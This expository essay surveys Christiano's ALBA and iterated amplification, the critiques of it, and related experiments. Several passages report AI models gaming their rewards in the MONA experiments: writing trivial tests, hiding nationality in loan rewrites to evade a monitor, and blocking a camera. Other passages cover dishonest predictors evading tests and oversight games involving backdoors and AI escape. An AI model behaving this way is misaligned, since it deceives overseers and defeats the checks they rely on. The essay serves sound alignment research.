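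Yudkowsky made a related objection to Christiano's use of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a model for amplification. The rules of Go determine who has won, so they always provide an external check on whether the program is improving. Yudkowsky imagined a network that plays somewhat better when it runs for longer, and a second network trained to jump straight to the first one's later internal state. Without the rules to correct them, he argued, the two networks can't improve beyond whatever the first would eventually settle on by itself. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person had only a short time.

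### X and only X

Yudkowsky was most interested in the scheme's use of imitation, which he thought could avoid a basic problem with training on scores. Training can easily reward a program for doing a task, but people want the program to do that task and nothing else. For example, anyone can check that a program solves Rubik's Cubes by running it, but it is much harder to check that it has no other effects, such as making a computer's memory chips send out mobile phone signals.

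Yudkowsky objected that imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a Go master than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from the master's. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have the person's properties and no others, but he argued that an AI capable of it would have to be extremely powerful, and the scheme would need that AI before having any way to align it.

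Yudkowsky would have trusted an inexact copy of Christiano if it was known to differ from him only by being slightly less intelligent, but not one that merely seemed human to other humans, since it could have any fault that a human can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said he didn't depend on it. He relied instead on informed oversight to reveal harmful side effects, and on searching for bad inputs, or proving there were none, to deal with rare failures. The imitations could then make mistakes "all over the place" as long as they never engaged in harmful optimisation. If someone convinced him that either method was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

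The February 2016 version of ALBA is weaker here than the version Yudkowsky was discussing. Its learners train only on scores, so they lack the protection that Yudkowsky valued in imitation. They depend entirely on the two methods Christiano named in his reply, and he had not worked out either one.

### The price of catching a dishonest imitator

In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested training a million varied predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one would be honest. When the predictors disagreed, people would test them against a real human and discard those that did badly. Yudkowsky estimated what this might require.

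Suppose the amplified system sends 10¹⁵ messages, and a dishonest predictor tries to corrupt 10⁹ of them. To give its false messages a chance of appearing, it has to take a millionth of the probability away from the true ones. Each test on a real human then counts against it by a factor of only 1 − 10⁻⁶. After a million tests, its odds have fallen by a factor of

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

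Seven million tests bring the factor to about 1 in 1,100. Among a million dishonest predictors, some can gain an advantage by gambling on unlikely outcomes, so Yudkowsky doubled the number of tests to 14 million. Each test takes a day of human thought, so all of them would take about 38,000 years. He suspected that the scheme might need this many tests for every predictor it removed.

Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of tests per bad predictor would be enough. He had also become pessimistic about this method and now had more hope for verification and for making networks transparent. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one "almost totally doomed". The calculation therefore counts against a method he had already given up, but it also shows how little random testing achieves against a system that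 misbehaves rarely and on purpose, a difficulty any replacement would have to overcome.

### No single setting of the variables

Overall, Yudkowsky argued that Christiano could answer each objection only by making another one worse. He saw no single set of choices that would make the whole scheme work.

| Choice | Difficulty if there is more of it | Difficulty if there is less of it |
|---|---|---|
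| Exactness of imitation | The imitator has to be powerful enough to be dangerous | The copy may lose the person's good qualities |
| Time for each simulated person | Builders can't collect enough examples for training | Workers can't learn the ideas they need |
| Ability of the learner | The scheme contains a powerful system that nobody can trust yet | The result is too weak to matter |
| Number of human tests | The project needs millions of trustworthy people | Dishonest predictors survive |

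Yudkowsky listed the conditions that would change his mind. AI powerful enough to learn the imitations would have to exist before unaligned AI ended the world. Imperfect imitations, and imperfect imitations of groups of them, would have to remain good. The groups would have to be able to decisively improve the world's prospects. There would also have to be a way to trust the learner that wasn't itself a solution to alignment, and it would have to work with perhaps 100 trustworthy people and a slowdown closer to twentyfold than a millionfold. He concluded that the scheme probably couldn't produce an aligned powerful AI unless its builders already had one. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use, because he thought real progress on any alignment difficulty was rare.

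Christiano agreed that most of these were legitimate difficulties but did not accept the conclusion. He thought they would also arise for other approaches, including MIRI's work on the theory of ideal agents, and that it was better to attack them directly. He felt he was making steady progress.

His replies weaken two rows of the table. An imitation that only has to avoid harmful optimisation can be much less exact, and he no longer wanted to test a million predictors. But both changes made the scheme depend more on informed oversight and on finding rare failures, so it needed working solutions to both problems at the same time as a working form of amplification. Yudkowsky's demand for one complete and consistent version was fair, and Christiano didn't claim to have one.

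### Approval-directed agents without the bootstrapping

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, rejected IDA because he thought it would never produce AI powerful enough to matter much. But he still saw promise in approval-directed agents, another part of Christiano's programme.

Byrnes built on a comparison by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An agent that maximises the output of a scoring program has a reason to rewrite the program. If the agent instead uses the current program to judge its plans, the plan to rewrite the program gets a low score. Likewise, an agent that maximises a human's later approval has a reason to deceive or brainwash the human. If the human judges the plan beforehand, brainwashing gets a low score too.

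No human could do this literally, because an AI might consider billions or trillions of plans. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for the human, which creates two problems. The substitute may differ from the real person, and it can't judge ideas the person wouldn't understand. ALBA was supposed to solve the second problem by making each overseer stronger than the last, but Byrnes wasn't using bootstrapping and needed another solution.

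Byrnes looked to human pride for an example. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into believing that Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it and feels ashamed, so he is less likely to go through with it. Byrnes suggested that an innate reward in the brain produces this effect, and that an AI might have something similar. The example shows that a highly intelligent mind can sometimes work this way, but not how to make the effect reliable, since Alex might still deceive Hugh if he has strong enough reasons.

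In the comments, one reader asked whether the limit on the judge's understanding affects people too. Perhaps the most brilliant people choose mathematics over philosophy because others can check their work in mathematics but not in philosophy. If so, the human example doesn't prove that the problem has a solution. The reader also pointed out that nothing corrects an imagined judge whose opinions drift away from what is really good. Byrnes replied that he was making a narrower point, that an admired figure may shape how a physicist behaves without being able to assess any physics. He was looking for mechanisms to study and did not yet have a plan for building a safe AI.

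Another commenter disputed the claim that IDA must be too weak, noting that GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, had probably solved an open problem in FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The commenter thought this suggested that Yudkowsky's argument against bootstrapping either proved too much or applied only to bootstrapping an *aligned* superintelligence. The result makes it harder to argue that such systems can't reach advanced ideas. But mathematics often provides an external check on answers, as the rules of Go do, and Yudkowsky's doubts were strongest where there is no such check.

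Byrnes expected IDA to be weak for a different reason. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he argued that people keep acquiring new ideas and building on them, which imitation learning alone can't do. A system that imitated this over a long period would have to run a real learning algorithm, and the new knowledge would come from that algorithm rather than from the imitation. Byrnes warned readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence. His argument applies more directly to the later, imitation-based versions of the scheme than to the original ALBA, but anything new that ALBA's controllers learn also has to be expressed in writing or wait for the next round of training.

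## How ALBA became iterated distillation and amplification

Christiano separated the general strategy from ALBA in March 2017. By the time Yudkowsky published his critique in May 2018, that strategy was known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). It is usually explained by comparing it to a program that plays Go.

### Tree search as amplification

In *AlphaGo Zero*, published on 18 October 2017, Silver and Hassabis announced a Go program from the AI company DeepMind that had started from random play and learned without any human games. The next day, Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, in which he called the program "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy".

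From the position on the board, AlphaGo Zero learns to compute two functions: p, which gives each possible move a probability, and v, which estimates which player will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead along possible sequences of moves. The search uses p to decide which moves to explore and v to judge the positions they lead to. This is slower than playing the move to which p gives the highest probability, which would take almost no time. Training then adjusts p to predict what the search chose.

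Suppose p gives a probability of 0.5 to an obvious capture and 0.1 to a quiet defensive move. The search follows both, finds that the capture leads to positions that v rates badly, and ends up giving the defensive move 0.7. Training shifts p towards these new figures. When a similar position comes up again, p suggests the defence immediately, and the search can use its 1,600 steps to look further ahead. The improved search then sets a better target for p. The cycle ends at a fixed point, where searching no longer changes the probabilities:

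p = Search(p)

The search amplifies p, and training distils the result back into p. Christiano proposed keeping this cycle but replacing tree search with another way of improving an agent, such as splitting a question into pieces and calling the agent on each piece. He didn't think tree search would be suitable outside Go, because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment. But an agent already close to aligned might become "both smarter and more aligned" if it could think for longer.

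This cycle appealed to Christiano because it doesn't start from a reward function, which nobody knew how to get right. If somebody could find a way to improve an agent while keeping it aligned, the cycle could make the agent very powerful.

AlphaGo Zero's search uses v to estimate who will win, though the post describes it a little loosely, as if it played games out to see. Only the games the program plays against itself run to the end, and the comparison with ALBA does not hold for those finished games.

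### Go has a winner

If AlphaGo Zero's value function v wrongly rates a position as winning, the program will lose games from that position, and training will correct v. The rules determine who won, no matter how badly both sides played. Christiano reposted his comparison of AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification on LessWrong in January 2019. A commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that a question-answering agent gets no such signal while it deliberates. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. This was part of his reason for testing amplification experimentally in 2018.

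Suppose the housing company's A₂ treats a cold flat as never urgent. To score an appointment on Thursday, B₂ asks copies of A₂ who lives in the flat, how cold it will get and how urgent the repair is. The copies answer that a baby lives there, that there will be a frost and that the repair isn't urgent, so B₂ gives the appointment 0.9 and A₃ learns to offer it. If the company ran A₃ for 1,000 steps, it would probably get the same judgement again. The agents have reached a fixed point, where more thinking doesn't change their answer, but the answer is wrong. A Go program with a comparable blind spot would lose games until it changed, whereas ALBA's agents will notice the error only if one of them happens to ask how a cold night affects a baby with a cough.

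Another commenter suggested that the agent also has contact with reality, since a person at the bottom of the process answers without its help. Steiner agreed that this is true of the collection of training data. This contact helps ALBA less than it helps the later versions, because in ALBA the human scores only the first learner, and the blind spot may appear at a higher level.

### Cotra's personal assistant

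In 2018 Ajeya Cotra summarised the scheme in a guest post called *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (IDA). LessWrong dates its copy 30 November 2018. Cotra presented IDA as a way around a trade-off between capability and safety. Training on long-term consequences can produce strategies no person would think of, but it is risky because it rewards a proxy for what people want. Narrow methods, in which an agent imitates a person or learns from a person's judgement of each choice, are much less risky but stop near the human level. IDA trains agents only with narrow methods and relies on amplification for any ability beyond that level.

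Cotra's example is a personal assistant. First, a human, H, trains an agent, A[0], by imitation. Cotra assumed a far more powerful form of imitation learning than existed, so A[0] can write emails and arrange meetings about as well as H. It has no skills that H lacks, but it is much faster, and many copies of it can run at once. H then does the same job again, delegating parts of it to copies of A[0]. One copy finds a time for the client's regular team meetings, another decides what to order for lunch, and another balances the client's budget. H combines their work into decisions that are better than H could make alone, though the process is slower and more expensive than using A[0] by itself. Cotra called this larger system Amplify(H, A[0]). The next agent, A[1], is then trained to produce the larger system's results quickly.

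In the second round, H delegates to copies of A[1], each of which can do alone what used to take H and a team. Suppose the client wants to move abroad. H can ask one copy to plan the move, another to work out the tax consequences and another to rearrange a year of appointments. With A[0], H would have had to break each of these tasks into small errands. H checks the three results against one another, and A[2] learns to produce the combined plan directly.

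Cotra's pseudocode is even shorter than ALBA's:

```
IDA(H):
    A = a randomly initialised agent
    repeat:
        A = Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

A random agent is no help to H, so the first overseer is in effect H alone, just as it is in ALBA.

One commenter calculated how many people each agent would be imitating. If the first agent is useless and H always consults two copies of the latest agent, the second agent imitates one person, the third imitates a group of 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and the fourth imitates a group of 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. After n rounds the agent imitates 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 after ten rounds and just over a million after twenty. The commenter considered this version safe because imitation is safe, but thought a version in which each agent maximises its overseer's score was unsafe, and asked for separate names for the two. ALBA is the second kind, so this safety argument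 doesn't apply to it. Even for imitation, the argument requires copies accurate enough to keep the person's motives, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could obtain them.

Cotra allowed scores as one of the narrow training methods, but her agent maximises the sum of its future scores. A reader objected that it might then create situations in which some action looks especially reasonable, much as someone might stage a threat to be seen defeating it. One suggested remedy was to reward only the change in how good the situation seems to a person, V(s₁) − V(s₀), so that staging a threat and removing it would earn nothing overall. But over a whole episode these changes add up to V(s_T) − V(s₀), so the agent is again working towards an outcome, which the narrow methods were supposed to avoid. Its proposer still thought this was fine over short periods. ALBA doesn't have the problem in this form because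 each action is its own episode.

### What has to be true, and at what price

Cotra listed conditions that seemed necessary, but probably not sufficient, for IDA to work. Distillation and amplification must each reliably preserve alignment, as in ALBA's two lemmas. There must also be a threshold of general ability above which a person with enough time, memory and similarly intelligent assistants could eventually solve any problem that any intelligent system could. Some human experts must already be above that threshold. These last two conditions restate the hope that amplification has no obstructions, but as a claim about people.

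Cotra expected the finished agent to cost no more to run than any other trained model, but she left open whether anyone could afford to train it. Ofer, a commenter on the AlphaGo Zero post, was pessimistic, mainly because of distillation, and expected developers who used only trustworthy training methods to fall far behind those who used whatever worked best. Ofer compared how long OpenAI would need, on a fixed budget, to build a generally capable AI and to build an aligned IDA agent. Ofer gave a 3% chance that the IDA agent would take at most 1.2 times as long, 5% for at most twice as long, 30% for at most ten times and 60% for at most a hundred times. Christiano had hoped in 2017 for only 20% more training computation at each level. Ofer's estimates are far higher, but they measure total time rather than computation per level, and they are guesses about a narrow form of IDA that distils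 only by supervised learning.

### How much the overseer sees

In Cotra's example, the human overseer H can read all the client's emails. Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) argues that Christiano had a much more restricted overseer in mind. It distinguishes a high-bandwidth overseer, who has between fifteen minutes and a day to study as much of a task as possible, from a low-bandwidth one, who sees only inputs from a limited set and passes on everything else unread. The restriction comes from security amplification, which tries to keep any single copy from seeing the whole of a dangerous input.

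Saunders translated Christiano's rough limits for a safe set, 10⁸ and 10³⁰ possible inputs, into phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 6 to 24 pixels of a picture in 16 shades of grey. Since the set is finite, a table listing the right response to each input could replace the human. Saunders concluded that in this version people must first work out an explicit way of reasoning for the AI to learn, instead of the AI learning to reason from them. This made Saunders more nervous about whether the approach would work.

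Christiano was more hopeful because of a game he had played three times. Two debaters disagree about what a picture shows and support their claims with simpler ones, such as that a cat has pointed ears or that two lines meet at 60 degrees. At the end, the judge may look at a single pixel. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggested to him that a system could recognise a cat even if its parts received only fragments of the picture.

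ALBA's controller, whose registers hold only a few short phrases, resembles the low-bandwidth overseer. Cotra's version is easier to understand and try out, but it gives up the protection of low bandwidth. A plausible result with a high-bandwidth overseer therefore isn't evidence that ALBA's narrow registers would be enough.

### The parts compared

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, implemented the general scheme and tested it on small algorithmic tasks. They trained a single agent, X, to predict the answers that H gives with X's help. H divides a question into subquestions, X answers them, and H combines the answers. A second model learns to predict H's part, which reduces the large amount of human time that the 2017 redesign seemed to require. The X that helps H is an average of recent versions over about 1,000 training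 batches. This resembles Christiano's earlier idea of consulting an older agent, and early trials suggested it made training more stable.

| Part | ALBA, February 2016 | IDA, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the amplifying | The trained agent, run for many steps as the controller | A human with many copies of the latest agent, or a model that predicts the human |
| What the learner trains on | The overseer's scores for its own actions | Usually the overseer's answers, with scores as an option |
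| Number of agents | A sequence of N separate learners | Successive versions for Cotra, one continuously trained agent for Christiano and colleagues |
| What limits the learner's capacity | A throttle at every level | With imitation, the quality of the overseer's answers |
| What the overseer sees | The situation, the action and the record of the computation, through short phrases | Anything from a whole task to a few words, depending on the version |
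| What each step should preserve | Alignment at a given capacity | Alignment in a looser sense, such as being benign or corrigible |

ALBA already started with a human and alternated between strengthening an agent and training its successor. It also depended on the claims that each of these two steps preserves alignment. The human has a larger role in Cotra's IDA because the human, H, takes part in every round.

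Annotated functional programming became one possible form of amplification. The imitation versions don't need the throttle, because a learner that copies its overseer's answers will normally be somewhat worse at them than the overseer. Christiano and colleagues observed this in their program, which dropped both the throttle and the kind of training that had made it necessary. But they suspected that many important applications would need a reward learned from the overseer, and a learner that maximises such a reward could again become better than its overseer at finding flaws in the scoring.

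### Any amplification with any distillation

Christiano collected his posts on the subject in a sequence in 2018. As Christiano, in *Iterated Amplification*, explained, its core is the March 2017 redesign. In an online discussion he defined iterated amplification even more simply, as a combination of two procedures:

1. Amplification increases an agent's capability.
2. Distillation uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent.

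Amplification and distillation alternate, each taking the other's output as its input. The process either starts with something aligned or uses an amplification step that works from any starting point. Christiano hoped that distillation would preserve alignment as long as the expert is "smart enough" relative to the agent it trains, and that amplification would preserve alignment and produce experts that meet this condition.

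ALBA fits this definition exactly. Its `amplify` is the first procedure and its `train` is the second, and it implements them using annotated functional programming and throttled reinforcement learning. It fits Cotra's pseudocode less well, since her amplification step always includes H. Christiano's definition allows amplification without H because he didn't think the human was essential. He thought it reasonably likely that people would start from a simple core of corrigible reasoning instead of a person.

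However, the class is so broad that belonging to it is little evidence of whether ALBA would work. AlphaGo Zero also belongs to it. When a participant in the discussion said it wasn't obvious what *didn't* count as amplification, Christiano answered that he had introduced the concept mainly as a tool for analysis. It splits alignment into two problems that look easier, although he expected at least one of them to contain almost all the difficulty. For ALBA, much of that difficulty is in the words "smart enough", which bring the Oversight Lemma's gap into the general definition. He didn't count debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, as an instance, but he thought the two methods would probably either both work or both fail.

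Recursive reward modelling is a proposal from DeepMind that arose mostly independently. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a model to predict the user's feedback and then training an agent to maximise the predicted reward. Once tasks become too complex for the user to evaluate, these agents help the user evaluate the next agent. Christiano considered the method an instance of iterated amplification, because the user and these assistants together form the amplified overseer, while the reward model and reinforcement learning do the distillation. The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues noted that this can fail for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, unless the user also asks for an explanation.

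Recursive reward modelling is in one way closer to ALBA than Cotra's example is, because its agents learn from scores rather than by imitation. But those scores depend on what happened, while ALBA's overseer judges an action before anyone knows the result. In the example of the unreliable repair firm, an overseer who waited to see whether the engineer came would give the bookings an average score of 0.37 instead of B₂'s 0.91, and the agent would learn to call the other firm.

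Judging in hindsight also lets an agent use knowledge that it can't explain to its overseer. Christiano described the drawback some years later, when a reader asked him, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* An agent that is allowed to do anything with good-looking consequences can take actions that no overseer would have recognised as good beforehand, so a group of weaker agents has to keep a stronger one in check. If the housing company's agent learned to mark repairs as finished, or to discourage tenants from complaining, the outcomes would look better than they were. Christiano expected that developers would probably also judge plans in advance, which could stop those that already look dangerous. The remaining risk would be that a strong agent could overpower slightly weaker ones with a plan that looked harmless.

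## What experiments since 2017 show about ALBA's assumptions

Nobody seems to have run ALBA with real learners. In the README of the paulfchristiano repository, Christiano hoped for a version practical enough to run "over the medium or long term", from which people could learn what works. The repository has 26 commits and no release, and its main function still contains a placeholder instead of a learner.

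The evidence about ALBA is indirect because researchers have tested several of its assumptions separately, often without ALBA in mind. Their successes usually depended on conditions that may not hold for ALBA.

### Learning from a few human judgements

ALBA's learner has to do well in every episode, although its overseer scores only a few. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested this with people as overseers, on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. The agent did not receive the real rewards. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred, which took them three to five seconds on average.

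A network called the reward predictor learned from these choices. It assigns a reward to every moment, and its training assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, a person should choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. If people choose it more often than that, training moves the totals further apart. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on the predicted rewards. This is a form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning in which the predictor supplies the missing scores. But the agent got no corrections of the kind Christiano had proposed for cheap rewards, so any consistent error in the predictor affected what it learned.

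People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. In the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. The games took 5,500 comparisons and the results were mixed. On Enduro, a driving game, human feedback worked better than the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. On Qbert, the agent never learned to complete the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. It wasn't clear how to write a reward function for a backflip, but the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

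The researchers asked for fewer comparisons as training went on, with each doubling of the training time adding about the same number. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the predictor captured only part of the real reward, because the agent's behaviour later changed. In the table tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its rallies repeated the same strokes endlessly. This failure supports ALBA's rule that the scoring rate should never fall to zero.

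The experiment is good evidence that scarce feedback can be enough, and affordable. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours of work, which would cost some $36 at the US minimum wage, against $25 for the computing. But the experiment didn't test informed oversight, because people could usually judge the behaviour in these tasks just by watching it, and nobody had to judge an agent that knew something important they didn't. The clips also showed the results of the agent's actions, at least for a second or two, whereas ALBA's overseer scores an action before anyone has seen its results.

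### Amplification and distillation without an outside check

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested whether alternating amplification and distillation can improve an agent when nobody checks the final answers. A small program took the place of the human overseer. It had a fixed method for dividing each kind of question and could look up single facts, but it couldn't see the whole problem. The largest versions of the five tasks were as follows:

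| What the agent is given | What it has to answer | Questions put to the overseer in training |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that moves each of 64 items to a new place | Where does an item end up after k moves? | 7,000 |
| 64 definitions, many of which refer to earlier ones | What is the value of this variable? | 6,000 |
| A value for every string of six binary digits | What is the sum over all strings that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |
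| 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | How far is it from one point to another? | 24,000 |
| 64 points joined into several separate trees | Which label belongs to the tree containing this point? | 20,000 |

Suppose the question is where item x ends up after 13 moves. Writing σ for a single move, the overseer uses the identity

σ¹³(x) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x)))

The overseer asks the agent where x is after six moves, asks where that answer is after six more, and looks up the thirteenth move itself. At first the agent answers at random, so this doesn't work. But the overseer can find the result of two or three moves by looking them up, and the agent learns to copy those answers. The overseer can then use the agent to answer questions about four to seven moves, then eight to fifteen, and so on. Five such stages reach 63 moves, the largest number in the experiment.

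The distance task can't be divided as neatly, because one part of it, finding the first point on the route, is as hard as the original question. The overseer asks the agent for a suggestion, compares it with either another suggestion or a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever seems closer to the goal. Random neighbours are occasionally better than the agent's suggestions, and the agent gradually learns from these small improvements.

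The agent learned all five tasks, with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question as the same kind of network trained directly on correct answers. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while the overseer handled at most 24,000 questions, because a second network learned to imitate how it divided questions and combined the answers. This supports Christiano's hope that a learner needs only limited contact with its overseer.

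The result also suggests that errors don't have to multiply from level to level. If each round of distillation added errors on 1% of questions, and the overseer relied on two answers from the level below, the error rates at the five stages would be roughly 1%, 3%, 7%, 15% and 31%. The agent avoided this growth in errors, presumably because continued training kept reducing its errors on the easier questions while it learned the harder ones.

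But these tasks suited the method well. Every question had a known method of division, and the overseer always got the right answer when it looked up a fact. Christiano and colleagues said the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks in this way. The agent also learned by imitation, so training didn't encourage it to search for answers that would fool the overseer. The experiments therefore support part of the Bootstrapping Lemma, that amplification can keep adding capability, but they don't test whether amplification or training on scores preserves good intentions.

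### Language models that learn from themselves

More recent training methods for language models contain a similar loop, though the amplification is often simpler. A model attempts the same problem several times, a filter selects the best attempts, and the model trains on them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the example of STaR, which keeps the lines of reasoning that reach the correct answer. According to the overview, even repeated self-distillation with no new data can help "up to a point". But self-improvement works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

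The filter matters. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025), the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, got worse when it trained on its own unfiltered outputs, but its outputs improved two smaller versions. This fits ALBA's requirement that the teacher be stronger than the student it is distilled into.

Some methods replace the external check with agreement among a model's own answers. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a model makes up problems and solves them, and it can be rewarded when its answers agree. It improved at arithmetic, algebra and programming without curated training data. The paper warns that models can reinforce their own errors without external correction.

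For example, suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right one otherwise. The majority answer from 15 attempts will be wrong about 79% of the time. Training on that answer makes the error more common, so the next majority is even more likely to be wrong. On questions the model usually gets right, the same process makes right answers more common. The average score can therefore rise while some mistakes become permanent.

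ALBA's overseer does more than count votes, but above the first level it also has no outside source of correct answers. The questions it is meant for, such as whether a plan serves the user, are rarely easy to check, so better mathematics scores are weak evidence that the loop would work on them.

### Judging an action before its results

ALBA treats each action as a separate episode and scores it in advance. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a very similar rule at Google DeepMind, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to increase its total reward over an episode, while MONA trains it to increase only the reward for its current action. That reward can include an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later, but it can't depend on what actually happens later. The agent can still carry out long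 plans, provided the overseer approves of each step. Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar idea.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action earns little by itself but makes it easier to get an undeserved reward later. The researchers gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning exactly the same rewards in three environments.

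In the programming environment, a language model first wrote tests for a task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the task. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list. The model can write ten correct tests in which the largest number is always 5, and then submit a program that always returns 5. Ordinary training taught the model this kind of trick, so its measured reward was high but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests, though it gave the model no incentive to write thorough ones.

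In the loan environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and with more doubt for an English one, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its performance.

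The last environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box, then pushed both boxes in and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, agents that looked only one step ahead became less reliable at the task. Letting them look a few steps further restored their performance without leading them to block the camera again, but ALBA's design has no setting for how far ahead an agent looks.

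A further test shows why the overseer must score an action before seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten loan application by having a fixed copy of the model decide on it and checking whether the decision was correct. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but the hidden messages returned because they influenced the copy's decisions. Recursive reward modelling and other methods that reward an action after seeing its consequences carry the same danger.

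This design choice has the most direct experimental support of any in ALBA. If the housing company's agent wrote a false note to make a later reply look better, it would gain nothing from the later score. But MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming environment, for example, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action, even by deception, which is how the Oversight Lemma fails. MONA therefore reduces opportunities for cheating but still needs an overseer that can detect the cheating that remains possible.

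MONA also has a drawback. AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, once played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but later proved brilliant. An agent that needs approval in advance would probably not have learned to play it.

### The distance between overseer and learner

Christiano thought ALBA's designers could make the steps between levels as small as they liked. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the size and number of steps affect the chance of success. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

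- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them.
- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a harmful feature hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to prevent an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

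1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Players with equal ratings are equally likely to win, and a 400-point lead gives a player ten-to-one odds of winning. Each model got separate ratings for playing the overseer and for playing the opponent. The researchers compared these with the model's general Elo score, taken from a public website where people compare different models' answers.

They then calculated the chance of success for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. When the final model's general score was 400 points above the first overseer's, even the best number of steps gave a chance that every step succeeded of 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, which makes the Debate figure less impressive.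 The chances generally fell further as the gap grew.

Whether more steps help depends on which side the game favours. The figures below come from the Elo formula for a gap of 400 points, assuming that general ability helps both sides equally. The first column shows the overseer's advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability.

| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
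|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier, but the overseer must win more of them. If the overseer has no advantage, the extra contests outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. In a game that strongly favours the overseer, the best step approaches 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, and steps smaller than that do worse.

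The games differed in how much extra ability helped each side. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but not better opponents. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the opponent more. Stronger models were more likely to produce backdoors that worked, though they were no better at disguising them.

ALBA's overseers are supposed to be stronger than the learners they score, so the low success rates for weak overseers don't apply to it directly. But every level still has to succeed. If the Elo formula applied to ALBA and each overseer had a 400-point lead, each overseer would succeed 91% of the time, but all ten levels in a row would succeed only 39% of the time. A 90% chance of success over ten levels would require a lead of about 790 points. Christiano leaves the step size open, and smaller steps would increase the lead, but they would also add levels, each of which could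 fail.

Engels and colleagues measured only single contests and multiplied the results, which assumes that the steps are independent, but a mistake in one step could make a mistake in the next more likely. They also told the models to behave deceptively instead of training them to, and gave the overseers no equivalent of ALBA's amplification. Their results are better evidence that long chains need very reliable steps than of how reliable ALBA's steps would be.

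### Weak teachers and strong students

Work on weak-to-strong supervision asks whether a teacher has to be stronger than its student at all. A weak model labels examples, a strong model trains on them, and researchers measure how much of the difference between the two the student recovers:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

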